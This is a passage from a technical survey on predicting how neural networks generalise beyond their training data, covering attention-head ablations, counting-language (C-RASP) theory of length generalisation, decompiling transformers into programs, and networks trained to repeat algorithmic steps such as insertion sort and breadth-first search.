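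Whether the ablation improved or worsened performance depended on the type of hierarchical head. A negative-depth detector gives most attention to positions of negative depth, where a string breaks the nesting rule. Networks with such heads on the test strings became worse at rejecting those strings after the ablation. A sign-matching head favours negative positions if the final depth is negative, and the remaining positions otherwise. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting the test strings after the ablation, so their attention patterns had made them less likely to apply the nesting rule. This may be because the test strings all end at depth zero, which makes a sign-matching head turn attention away from the positions that break the rule. The authors leave open whether these heads are a by-product of learning to nest or a useful part that malfunctions on shifted data.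 Evening out all the attention at once is a blunt intervention, but ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern in a weaker form.

These effects could not have been predicted from the familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on those strings became negative-depth detectors on the test strings. When the authors classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The presence of a depth-related pattern remained predictive on the shifted data, but descriptions of what individual heads do often stopped being accurate.

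Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules disagree on sentences like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Of the networks with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on these sentences, and 85% of the networks that followed it had such a head. Ablating these heads changed the average score by less than a percentage point. Attention again predicted the rule, but this time the heads did not work against it. Li and colleagues describe the bracket result as proof that heads can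 work against the rule their attention predicts, not as a general finding. In both tasks they knew the two candidate rules beforehand, and therefore what pattern to look for, so the method has not yet predicted a rule that nobody had thought of.

### Similar activations, simplified copies and preserved circuits

Other researchers had tried to predict behaviour on shifted data without looking for a specific pattern. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used the same 100 BERT runs. They measured how far each run's activations on familiar sentence pairs were from those of the run that did best on the hardest word-overlap examples in HANS. Greater distance tended to go with a larger gap in accuracy on those examples, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the measure of distance. (A rank correlation of 1 means that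 two orderings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) For smaller BERT models that also differed in their pretraining seed, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.24 on tests involving antonyms and numbers. The method also needs a reference run, and Ding and colleagues chose theirs by its accuracy on the shifted data, which a forecaster would not know.

A common way to interpret a network is to simplify it first, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified copy still behaves like the original on data that differs from the training data. They trained two-layer transformers to continue nested strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of at most 10. The original models' accuracy at predicting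 closing brackets was perfect on familiar nesting patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than in training.

The second attention layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of numbers that represent the positions. Copies of the network with these lists compressed to as few as four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but diverged considerably on new ones. Someone who studied only a compressed copy would conclude that the network generalises worse than it does. An eight-dimensional copy failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The compression seems to keep coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that matter on unfamiliar strings.

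A different simplification instead made the network look more general than it was. Friedman and colleagues had the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This simplified copy matched the original network on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The problem also appeared in four-layer networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java, and simplified copies matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but no less well on Java functions with deeper nesting. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. With one head simplified, agreement on such names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for a new language. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might narrow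 the gaps, but the simplification could still drop features that account for little of the variation but matter for generalisation.

In September 2026, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, proposed a score for ranking image classifiers by how well their internal computation survives a change of visual style. They add small trainable modules to a frozen, pretrained network. For each class, such as dogs, and each style, such as photos or paintings, they switch off units one at a time. They keep the units that affect the class's score most and record how strongly units in one layer influence those in the next. The result is a graph, which they call a circuit. Let S(i, j) be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The score is

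alignment = average of S(i, i) − average of S(i, j) over all i ≠ j

If same-class circuits have an average similarity of 0.7 and different-class circuits 0.3, the alignment is 0.4. High alignment means the network uses much the same parts for dogs in photos and dogs in paintings, and different parts for horses.

The authors tested 48 models with various architectures, training objectives and forms of regularisation. They trained each model on all but one of the styles in a dataset, then compared the models' ranking by alignment across the training styles with their accuracy on the omitted style. The rank correlation was 0.88 on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 0.82 and 0.79 on two datasets with more classes. Ranking the models by ordinary validation accuracy on the training styles gave correlations of 0.73, 0.68 and 0.62.

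Extracting the circuits takes labelled images from several styles as well as the trained modules, although Banerjee and colleagues present the method as prediction from a model's weights alone. With only one training style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The researchers prove that the ranking by alignment becomes stable as the number of sampled styles grows. They assume that better alignment goes with better accuracy, and support this with their experiments and a proof for the limiting case of perfect accuracy. So far the method covers only classification.

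The score would be hard to apply to the bracket networks, which learned from a single source of strings. The authors also report that it distinguishes models with different training objectives much more easily than models that differ only in their starting weights. They fixed the random seed throughout their experiments, so the 48 models give no evidence about differences due to the seed alone, such as those among the 100 BERT runs.

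## Strings longer than any in training

Li and colleagues kept their bracket strings to at most 40 symbols, so their tests could tell two rules apart but could not show whether either rule holds on longer strings. Other researchers train transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and test them on strings of 100, 150 or 500. The networks stay almost perfect on some tasks, but on others their accuracy collapses soon after the training limit, even though they had mastered the short strings. Researchers can now predict the outcome fairly well by checking whether a short program that does little more than count can solve the task.

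### The short-program conjecture

RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One instruction selects earlier positions in a string, another averages the values at those positions, and others transform the result at each position separately. The same RASP program works on a string of 10 symbols or 10,000. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that transformers are likely to generalise to strings longer than those in training on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts what a program can do with position numbers.

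*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises the evidence. Transformers trained on short inputs could count, find the most frequent item, sort a list, and copy a list without repeated items when given longer inputs. All of these tasks have RASP-L programs. The transformers failed on longer inputs in addition, copying lists with repeated items, and parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), none of which had a known RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to improve the results on parity and addition, and reported the first strong length generalisation on both by transformers trained from scratch.

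The conjecture had two weaknesses. A short program proves only that suitable weights exist. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that training may not find them easily, because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so when researchers found no RASP-L program for a task, they could not prove that none existed.

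### Programs that count

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) make the idea more rigorous with C-RASP, a counting language with an exact definition. Each line of a C-RASP program computes either a truth value or a whole number at every position i of the string. A line can test which symbol is at i, combine truth values from earlier lines, count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true, or add, subtract and compare counts. The program's answer is the truth value of its last line at the final position of the string.

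Majority, the question whether a string has more 1s than 0s, takes one comparison:

ones(i) = number of 1s among the first i symbols

zeros(i) = number of 0s among the first i symbols

accept if zeros(n) + 1 ≤ ones(n)

The nesting rule for brackets has a C-RASP program too. Subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones gives the depth d(i), and two more lines complete the program:

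bad(i) = number of positions j ≤ i at which d(j) < 0

accept if bad(n) = 0 and d(n) = 0

The line for bad(i) counts over the results of earlier counts, so this program has two levels of counting, while majority has one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that no one-layer transformer learned to check nesting.

Huang, Yang and colleagues also let C-RASP programs use position marks that repeat with a fixed period, such as "i is even", and refer to positions a fixed distance back, such as i − 1. With a periodic mark, a program can check whether a string of a's has even length, which plain C-RASP cannot do. The marks do not help with parity, because the number of 1s so far has no fixed relation to the position.

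A network can copy a list without repeats by finding the earlier place where the item it has just written occurred, then writing the item that came next. If the list has repeats, there may be many matches with different items after them. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings, by measuring how much information has to pass from the first half of an input to the second. For tasks that C-RASP can express, about C · log N bits are enough, where N is the length of the first half and C does not depend on N. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas an arbitrary string of 1,000 0s and 1s takes 1,000. The same argument rules out adding long numbers.

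### What the guarantee assumes

Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will eventually generalise on any task that has a C-RASP program. For each n, the learner has the right output for every string of up to n/2 symbols. Among the transformers that have room for n symbols and reproduce all of these outputs, it chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits of precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention that depends on position alone, which discourages accidental links between places too far apart to have occurred together in training. The transformers may use positions only through the distances between them.

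The theorem guarantees that, for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to n symbols, twice its training length. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove this by showing that only finitely many different algorithms have scores within a given limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by each of them, only right algorithms remain. A memorised list of valid strings like 01, 0011 and 000111 would need a new entry for each new length, so it could not cover ever-longer strings with a fixed score.

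Unlike this idealised learner, a real network trains on a tiny sample of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits. Standard training also does not minimise the score, although the authors argue that the usual random initial weights keep the penalty on positions small in wide networks. The theorem gives no value for N₀, and it does not prove that a network must fail at twice the training length on a task outside C-RASP. Nor could anyone have used it to predict which rule Li and colleagues' networks would learn, because both bracket rules have C-RASP programs, and the idealised learner's data would have included the strings that the two rules classify differently.

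### Why one bit matters less in a longer string

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* notes that when a transformer mostly ignores position, its first layer roughly averages all the inputs. For a string of n bits, k of which are 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly produces k/n. Changing one bit moves this average by 1/n, which is 0.02 for 50 bits and less than 0.007 for 150.

Majority depends only on whether k/n, the fraction of 1s in the string, is above 1/2. This threshold is the same for every length n, and a single bit matters only in a near-tie. Parity, however, changes whenever any bit changes, and the average does not determine it. For example, 01 and 0011 both average 1/2, but the first has an odd number of 1s and the second has an even number. The network could get the length from a marker at the start of the string, which receives 1/(n + 1) of the attention when attention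 is spread evenly. The layers after the averaging would then have to switch between "odd" and "even" n times as k goes from 0 to n. The output of a ReLU network of fixed size can change direction only a limited number of times, so this method fails beyond some length.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained transformers with many different settings on majority and parity, using strings of up to 50 bits. On majority, a one-layer network with a width of only 16 was right on every test string up to length 150. The best parity network, which had four layers and a width of 256, scored 93.9% at the training lengths, 67.5% at lengths 51 to 100, and 63.2% at lengths 101 to 150, compared with about 50% for guessing.

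A recurrent network has a much easier way to compute parity. It only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and two ReLU neurons, u and v, can do this:

new u = ReLU(u + v − x)

new v = ReLU(x − u − v)

Both u and v start at 0, and x is the incoming bit. The sum u + v is 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the pair (u, v) goes through (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). All the values are whole numbers, so no error builds up, however long the string is. The updates closely resemble those for the running maximum in ARC's 432-weight network. Training may still fail to find the exact weights, as it did with the leaky counters of Lan and colleagues. In earlier work that Huang, Yang and colleagues cite, though, LSTMs did well on all of a standard set of 17 formal languages, while transformers had mixed results.

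The two-neuron network is an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states in which each incoming symbol determines the next state. The languages that automata can recognise are called regular. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot take one step per symbol, but it can use shortcuts. One shortcut combines the effects of neighbouring pairs of symbols, then of neighbouring pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes 6 rounds for 50 symbols and 8 for 150. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and others proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the string's length is enough for every automaton, and that a fixed number is enough for a large class that includes parity. These proofs show which computations a transformer can carry out with suitable weights, but not that training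 on short strings will find weights that work on longer ones. Letting a transformer write out intermediate steps can help, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a finite alphabet, length generalisation is still guaranteed only for problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

### Predictions for automata

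Huang, Yang and colleagues tested how well C-RASP predicts length generalisation on eight algorithmic tasks and the 17 formal languages. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150, counting a string as correct only if the network was right at every step. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Because they chose each network's settings partly by its accuracy on strings of up to 100 symbols, the results for lengths 101 to 150 are the better test.

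One of the four languages is a simple memory task. Each string consists of 0s, 1s and 2s, and is valid if its last symbol other than a 2 is a 0. An automaton only has to store the latest 0 or 1, a form of memory engineers call a flip-flop. The networks of Huang, Yang and colleagues failed to generalise on this language, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues later trained a one-layer transformer that scored 100% on strings of length 101 to 150.

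Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test was too easy because it made the strings longer without making them harder in other ways. A rough calculation supports this. If the three symbols are equally common, only about one in 600 strings of 150 symbols contains ten or more 2s in a row, so a network that looked back only ten places would get nearly all the random strings right. A better test would place a long run of 2s after the symbol that matters.

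Yang, Veseli and colleagues replaced the search for C-RASP programs with an algorithm. Given any automaton, it decides whether plain C-RASP, without position information, can recognise the automaton's language. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the automaton's states. By a classical theorem, every automaton can be built from flip-flops and reversible machines, in which every step can be undone. The smallest reversible machine computes parity. C-RASP can express neither flip-flops nor reversible machines, so the researchers needed different building blocks. They proved that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those built from layers of counters with fixed limits, such as a counter for bracket depth up to some maximum.

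The theory separates languages that look almost the same. In one language, every string is a sequence of the blocks ab and bbaa. In another, the blocks are ab and aabb. Count each a as +1 and each b as −1, and let the depth be the running total. In the bbaa language, the depth is −1 after the first b of a bbaa block and again after bba, but a different symbol has to follow in each case. A program can tell the two places apart with the quantity

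(number of positions so far at depth −1) − 2 · (number of positions so far at depth −2)

This is 1 after b, −1 after bb, and 0 after bba and bbaa. Blocks of the form ab never go below zero, so they don't affect it.

In the aabb language, the depth is 1 both after the first a of a block, where either symbol can follow, and after aab, where only b can. The corresponding quantity, with depths 1 and 2, fails because every ab block also passes through depth 1 and adds 1 to the total. After many such blocks the total can be any size, so no fixed comparison separates the two places. The general theory also rules out every other combination of counts. These results apply to networks without position encodings. A program that can look back at neighbouring positions can handle the aabb language, because the last three symbols determine what can come next.

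Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages, using transformers without position encodings. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on up to 500. The networks stayed almost perfect on languages in C-RASP, but usually failed soon after the training limit on the others. However, for each language they chose the settings that did best on the longest strings, then tried up to 1,000 random seeds to find five networks with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Their main results show the best of the five. The successes therefore show that training can produce a network that generalises, but a typical run may do worse. The failures are more convincing, because the same search found no network that generalised.

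### Recovering the programs from trained networks

Correct predictions do not establish that the networks carry out counting programs, so Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested this directly by translating trained transformers into a version of RASP and simplifying the result. The translation contains a line for every path that information can take through the network. It is exact if layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position according to how widely they vary, can be replaced by a fixed scaling. The simplification removes lines that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables with standard ones, such as a test for equal symbols. The researchers counted a program as recovered if it gave the same output as the network on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols.

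They trained networks on strings of length up to 50, and counted a task as generalising if a network scored at least 90% at lengths 101 to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best.

| Tasks | Generalised | Program recovered | Did not generalise | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks on which models did not generalise were parity, addition and copying with repeats. One language counted as a failure scored 88.3%, just below the threshold.

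The program for finding the most frequent symbol has three lines. In plain words, they are

shares = average of all the symbols, each written as a list with a single 1

scores = shares

prediction = softmax(scores)

For the string bacaba, the symbol a becomes (1, 0, 0), b becomes (0, 1, 0) and c becomes (0, 0, 1). Their average, excluding the start and end markers, is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second line uses each symbol's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The most probable answer is a, which is correct. The program works the same way for strings of any length, but the gap between the top two shares can be as small as 1/n for a string of n symbols, so limited precision would eventually cause errors.

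Two very different networks yielded this program. The full translation of a one-layer network had 56 lines, and that of a four-layer network had 16,201,616. Ten one-layer networks with different random seeds also all yielded the same program, though their internal connections differed. On another task, listing all the whole numbers between two given ones, only one seed in ten produced a network that generalised.

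A program for nested brackets uses the start marker as a unit of measurement. It applies to strings with at most four brackets open at once. An averaging step computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. A second step permits another opening bracket only if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 · share of start markers

Every string has exactly one start marker, so multiplying both sides of the comparison by the total number of symbols gives the correct rule, that fewer than four brackets are open. All the shares shrink as the string grows, but the comparison stays valid. The network can therefore use averages instead of counts, as long as it can still detect the differences between them.

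Recovering a program is strong evidence, because anyone can run it on new strings and compare its answers with the network's. But the two may disagree on up to 10% of strings, and they were compared only on strings of up to 150 symbols. A program can also describe a network that makes mistakes. In a task that interleaves three majority questions, two of ten networks yielded programs, although none of the ten generalised.

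We learn much less from a failure to recover a program. The network may have no short program, or the method may have missed one, for instance because a fixed scaling could not replace layer normalisation. The method failed to recover programs for five languages on which the networks scored 100% at lengths 101 to 150. One of these languages consists of nested brackets with at most three open at once. The method recovered counting programs for limits of 2, 4 and 12, so it would be surprising if a limit of 3 required an entirely different kind of algorithm.

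Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also searched for programs that matched six networks only up to length 50. These networks were almost perfect on short strings and poor on long ones. The search succeeded for three of them, so the earlier failure in those cases reflected the networks' behaviour on long strings, not disorder on short ones. The other three stayed complicated even on the short strings, which they handled almost perfectly. The researchers regard such failures as a finding about transformers that do not generalise, but a better method might still recover programs from some of these networks.

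### How long the training strings must be

Training strings have to be long enough to rule out every wrong program. The length complexity for programs of a given size is the shortest length such that any two of them that ever give different answers do so on some string no longer than that. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can compute this length for C-RASP, or even an upper limit on it. This holds even for programs with only two levels of counting. The length exists for every program size, because there are finitely many programs of each size, but it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

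Their proof turns equations into strings. For x · y = z, one such string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

where capital and small letters are different symbols and the spaces are only for readability. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and 2 · 3 = 6. A C-RASP program can compare counts to check that every block has the right form. By joining such pieces, the authors can construct a program for any polynomial equation that accepts some string if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and accepts nothing otherwise. If someone could compute a limit on the length complexity, they could run this program on every string up to that limit and find out whether the equation has a solution. A classic theorem, the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, rules out any procedure that does this for all equations.

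The necessary training length does have a limit for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision throughout, including inside attention, but that limit is exponential in the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts only a string of exactly 1,000,000 a's can be short, because that number takes only 20 digits in binary. Yet it agrees with a program that rejects everything on all strings of up to 999,999 symbols. Simple tasks can require much shorter strings. For C-RASP programs with one level of counting, which include majority, an earlier result limits the necessary length to roughly the square of the largest constant in the program.

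Experiments have so far found only partial length generalisation. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite transformers that generalised from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, and write that performance inevitably degrades at long enough lengths. They offer their theorems as one reason, but the theorems concern the worst case among all programs of a given size, so they cannot explain why a network would fail on majority in particular. Rounding errors are a more direct explanation for that task, because the margin in a near-tie shrinks as 1/n for strings of length n.

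Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, examined how the number of training strings trades off against their length. A transformer with fixed precision behaves like an automaton that can move forward through a limited series of states but can never return to one that it has left. Short random strings rarely get far enough to reveal what happens in the later states. Let N be the number of training strings, K their maximum length, s the number of different symbols, and C an upper limit on the number of forward moves. With high probability, the error on strings of any greater length is at most

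constant / (N · a(K))

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a chance of 1/s. If K is smaller than C, a(K) is zero and the formula gives no guarantee, however many strings there are. With two symbols and C = 15, a(K) is 1/32,768 for K = 15 and about 0.57 for K = 30. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings that the guarantee requires by a factor of nearly 19,000. Once a(K) is close to 1, extra length brings little benefit.

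In one of their experiments, transformers had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared so far. If every letter is equally likely, a string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so a network that always answers "no" is almost never wrong on such strings. In a string of 60 letters, all 15 appear 78% of the time. In tests on strings five times as long as the training strings, networks trained on fewer, longer strings often did far better than networks trained on more, shorter strings with the same total number of symbols. The comparison included only networks with perfect accuracy on their training data.

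The constants in the formula are so large that it cannot be used to choose the length of training strings for an actual network. The theory also does not cover the usual position encodings. Transformers with fixed precision throughout cannot compute the majority function on strings of every length.

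## Sorting by repeating a learned step

A network that has learned a single step of an algorithm can repeat it as often as the input requires, whereas a transformer cannot take more steps on a longer string. Researchers often train such step-repeating networks on the algorithm's intermediate results as well as its final answers, hoping they will follow the algorithm. But a network may ignore the intermediate results, or reproduce them all in training and still make mistakes when run for more steps.

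### A textbook algorithm as training data

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) turns 30 algorithms from a standard textbook into training data. Each problem becomes a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. In sorting, each number is a node linked to every other node. At each step, the nodes exchange messages and update their states, and the network predicts the algorithm's next intermediate result, called a hint. The network then repeats the step with the same weights. The training loss includes errors in both the hints and the final answer. The network trains on lists of 16 items and is tested on lists of 64.

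Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and moves each number to its place among those already sorted. Veličković and colleagues trace it on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1:

| Step | Number inserted | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

An ordinary program would move each number one place at a time. The benchmark treats a whole insertion as one step, because a network in which every node receives messages from every other node can find the right place at once. The network's output is a pointer from each number to the one before it in the sorted order. In principle, the network could use the same connections to skip the insertions and find the largest number below each number in the first step.

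The five network designs in the 2022 tests scored between 20% and 71% on insertion sort with 64 items. The design that scored 20% had been the best of the five on most tasks at 16 items.

### Sorted too early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort. Over 1,000 training updates, the loss on the final answer fell quickly while the loss on the hints barely fell. The network's accuracy on a representative hint was low at all 15 steps.

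They then took the part of the network that reads out the final answer, which normally runs only after the last step, and applied it after every step. It gave the correct sorted order for 5 of 64 test lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

The five-number list shows why the network cannot be following insertion sort. After step 2, the algorithm has 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, with the 1 still at the end because the algorithm has not reached it. If a network's state already gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 at that point, the network must have used the 1. In a list of 16, four steps of insertion sort leave the last 11 numbers untouched, and only about one random list in 170 billion would be fully sorted by then.

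Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour "rush-to-output". They caution that the read-out was not trained for use at intermediate steps, and that an early answer doesn't show which procedure produced it. Their loss curves also cover only a tenth of the 10,000 updates in the original benchmark, so the network might have learned the hints later. A shortcut can still be a good algorithm, since a network that correctly identifies every number's predecessor would sort lists of any length, though not by insertion. The early answers are evidence that the network isn't using insertion sort, but they don't show whether its own method would work on longer lists.

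### Every hint right, and still wrong

Better training on the hints might not solve the problem. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied breadth-first search, which starts at one node of a graph and spreads to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. They trained 23 copies of a recurrent network, with different random seeds, on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes. They tested the copies on chains of 64 clusters, each made of 16 nodes that all link to one another.

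Six of the 23 copies failed, although all six had reproduced every hint on every training graph. They got some steps exactly right, then marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One copy made its first mistake at step 16 and had marked the whole graph as reached by step 17.

The number of links at each node, an input that breadth-first search does not need, triggered the failure. Nodes in the test chains have at least 15 links, while those in the training graphs average about five. With inputs this high, the hidden state moves towards values that the network classifies as "reached". Training did not penalise this, because the search finished within five steps in 99% of the training graphs, and "reached" was then correct for nearly every node. Resetting the hidden state every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six copies.

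All 23 copies were perfect on mazes that take about 400 steps to search, where nodes have only two links on average, so depth alone did not cause the failure. Holding the extra input at an ordinary value during the test repaired all six copies. When the researchers added 200 densely linked graphs to the training data and trained again, every copy passed every test. The hints had been correct, but the original graphs contained too few cases in which a drifting state would cause a visible mistake.

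### Six labels and a swap

A network that carries less information from one step to the next has less that can drift. In Mylonas and Spyropoulos's replacement for insertion sort, each position in the list keeps only a value and one of six labels. The labels mark the two numbers being compared, the number being inserted, the next number to insert, and positions with no current role, and one label combines two roles. After every step, the network converts its internal state at each position back into a label and discards the rest. Errors therefore disappear unless they are large enough to change a label.

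Each position has links only to its neighbours, and a step is now a single comparison. Inserting the 3 into 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 takes three steps. The 3 swaps with the 6 to give 2, 4, 3, 6, 7, then with the 4 to give 2, 3, 4, 6, 7. The comparison with the 2 then ends the insertion. A learned gate g on each link decides whether a value moves:

new value at v = Σ g(u→v) · value at u + (1 − Σ g(u→v)) · value at v

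where the sums run over the neighbours u of position v. During testing, every gate is either 0 or 1. If the gates between two neighbours are open in both directions, the neighbours swap values. If they are closed, both keep their own. The network copies values without recalculating them, so they stay exact.

A separate part of the network moves the labels. The next position in line needs a signal when the current insertion ends, but the comparison that determines this may take place far away. An extra node therefore uses attention to collect information from all the links and passes a summary to every position.

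After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of length 16, 64 and 128. A random list of 16 numbers needs 60 swaps on average and a list of 128 needs 4,064, so the network repeated its step far more often than in training.

### How much the designers supplied

Besides the correct labels and values at each step, the network needed a training signal for the extra node that indicated whether the current insertion had ended. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had expected the labels and values to be enough supervision, but without the added signal, the network sorted none of the test lists, even at length 16. The extra node had access to the information about whether an insertion had ended in both versions, but the network learned to use it only with direct supervision.

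The unsupervised version may have learned something despite its score of 0%. A list counts only if it is fully sorted at the end of the run, and one mistake can ruin it. If each of 60 steps had a 10% chance of an uncorrected mistake, fewer than one list in 500 would come out sorted.

The designers supplied much more than that signal. They chose the chain of neighbours and the six labels, and gave the network the correct label and value after every training step. They also gave it the result of every comparison as a 0 or 1, so it never had to compare two numbers itself, a task that ARC's ten-weight network performs slightly inaccurately. The network still had to learn roughly a short table of rules, such as "if the left number is larger, swap the two and move the labels one place left". The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn such a table exactly, but much weaker evidence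 that it will discover insertion sort from examples. Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe a trade-off between reliability and built-in knowledge.

The design may also work less well on much longer lists, because the extra node's attention spreads over more links as the list grows. If the two relevant links, one in each direction between the numbers being compared, each score 5 points higher than all the others, together they receive 91% of the attention in a list of 16, 54% in a list of 128 and 13% in a list of 1,000. The 5-point margin is an assumption, and the trained network may have learned a larger one.

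### Checking every transition

The insertion-sort network adapts an earlier design for graph algorithms from *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024). The earlier network also keeps discrete states and handles numbers separately, but it uses hard attention. Each node takes its message only from the neighbour with the highest score, so the attention does not spread out on larger graphs. Numbers such as road lengths can only break ties between neighbours whose states are equally important. The network can add or move these numbers, but it cannot mix them into its states.

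After training with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network made no mistakes on six tasks, including breadth-first search and shortest paths, in graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On breadth-first search at that size, a standard network gave the right answer for 98.5% of nodes but did not get a single graph entirely right.

Discrete states also make a proof possible. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, and there are finitely many combinations. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked them all, along with the rule for choosing the message, and concluded that the trained network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size. The proof is far stronger evidence than a perfect test score, but it applies only to the networks they checked. They do not guarantee that every training run will find the right transitions.

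Without the discrete states, the network did no better than standard ones. When trained without hints, it never reached a perfect score on breadth-first search, even on validation data. The best networks trained without hints used their states as labels for distance from the start, and a network with k states failed at distances greater than k. They had learned something like a list of known cases rather than a rule they could repeat indefinitely.

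### Running for longer without hints

Other researchers train a repeated step only on final answers, without specifying the intermediate results. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) did this for three tasks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, then ran the networks for more steps on harder problems.

In the prefix-sum task, each output bit gives the parity of the input so far, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings. They solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings with about as many steps as in training, and over 90% with extra steps. Networks without a repeated step reached at most 53%, even with hundreds of layers. In the maze task, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes after 20 steps and over 70% after 25. On chess puzzles harder than those in training, extra steps helped only modestly.

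The network did not always keep a correct answer. In one maze, it found the correct path, kept it for two steps and then changed a few squares. The researchers partly avoided this problem by taking each answer from the step at which the network was most confident.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, 2022) called the decay "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the network the original problem again at every step, so the problem cannot be lost as the network's state changes. The second, progressive loss, starts some of the training from the partly finished state reached after a random number of steps, which makes the network less able to rely on the step number.

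With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, compared with 0% for the earlier design. They needed about 200 steps, although training had used at most 30. Longer strings need more steps because each step passes information only a few places along the string. Networks trained with both changes on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74% of 201 × 201 mazes. With recall alone, they solved 83% of the 59 × 59 mazes.

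Bansal and colleagues also let a network work on one maze for 50 steps and then replaced its state with one from a different maze. A network with recall went back to solving the original maze, while one without recall would have continued with the other maze. Networks with recall also recovered after the researchers set the whole state to zero. Their states changed less and less as they ran, which suggests that they reach an answer and keep it.

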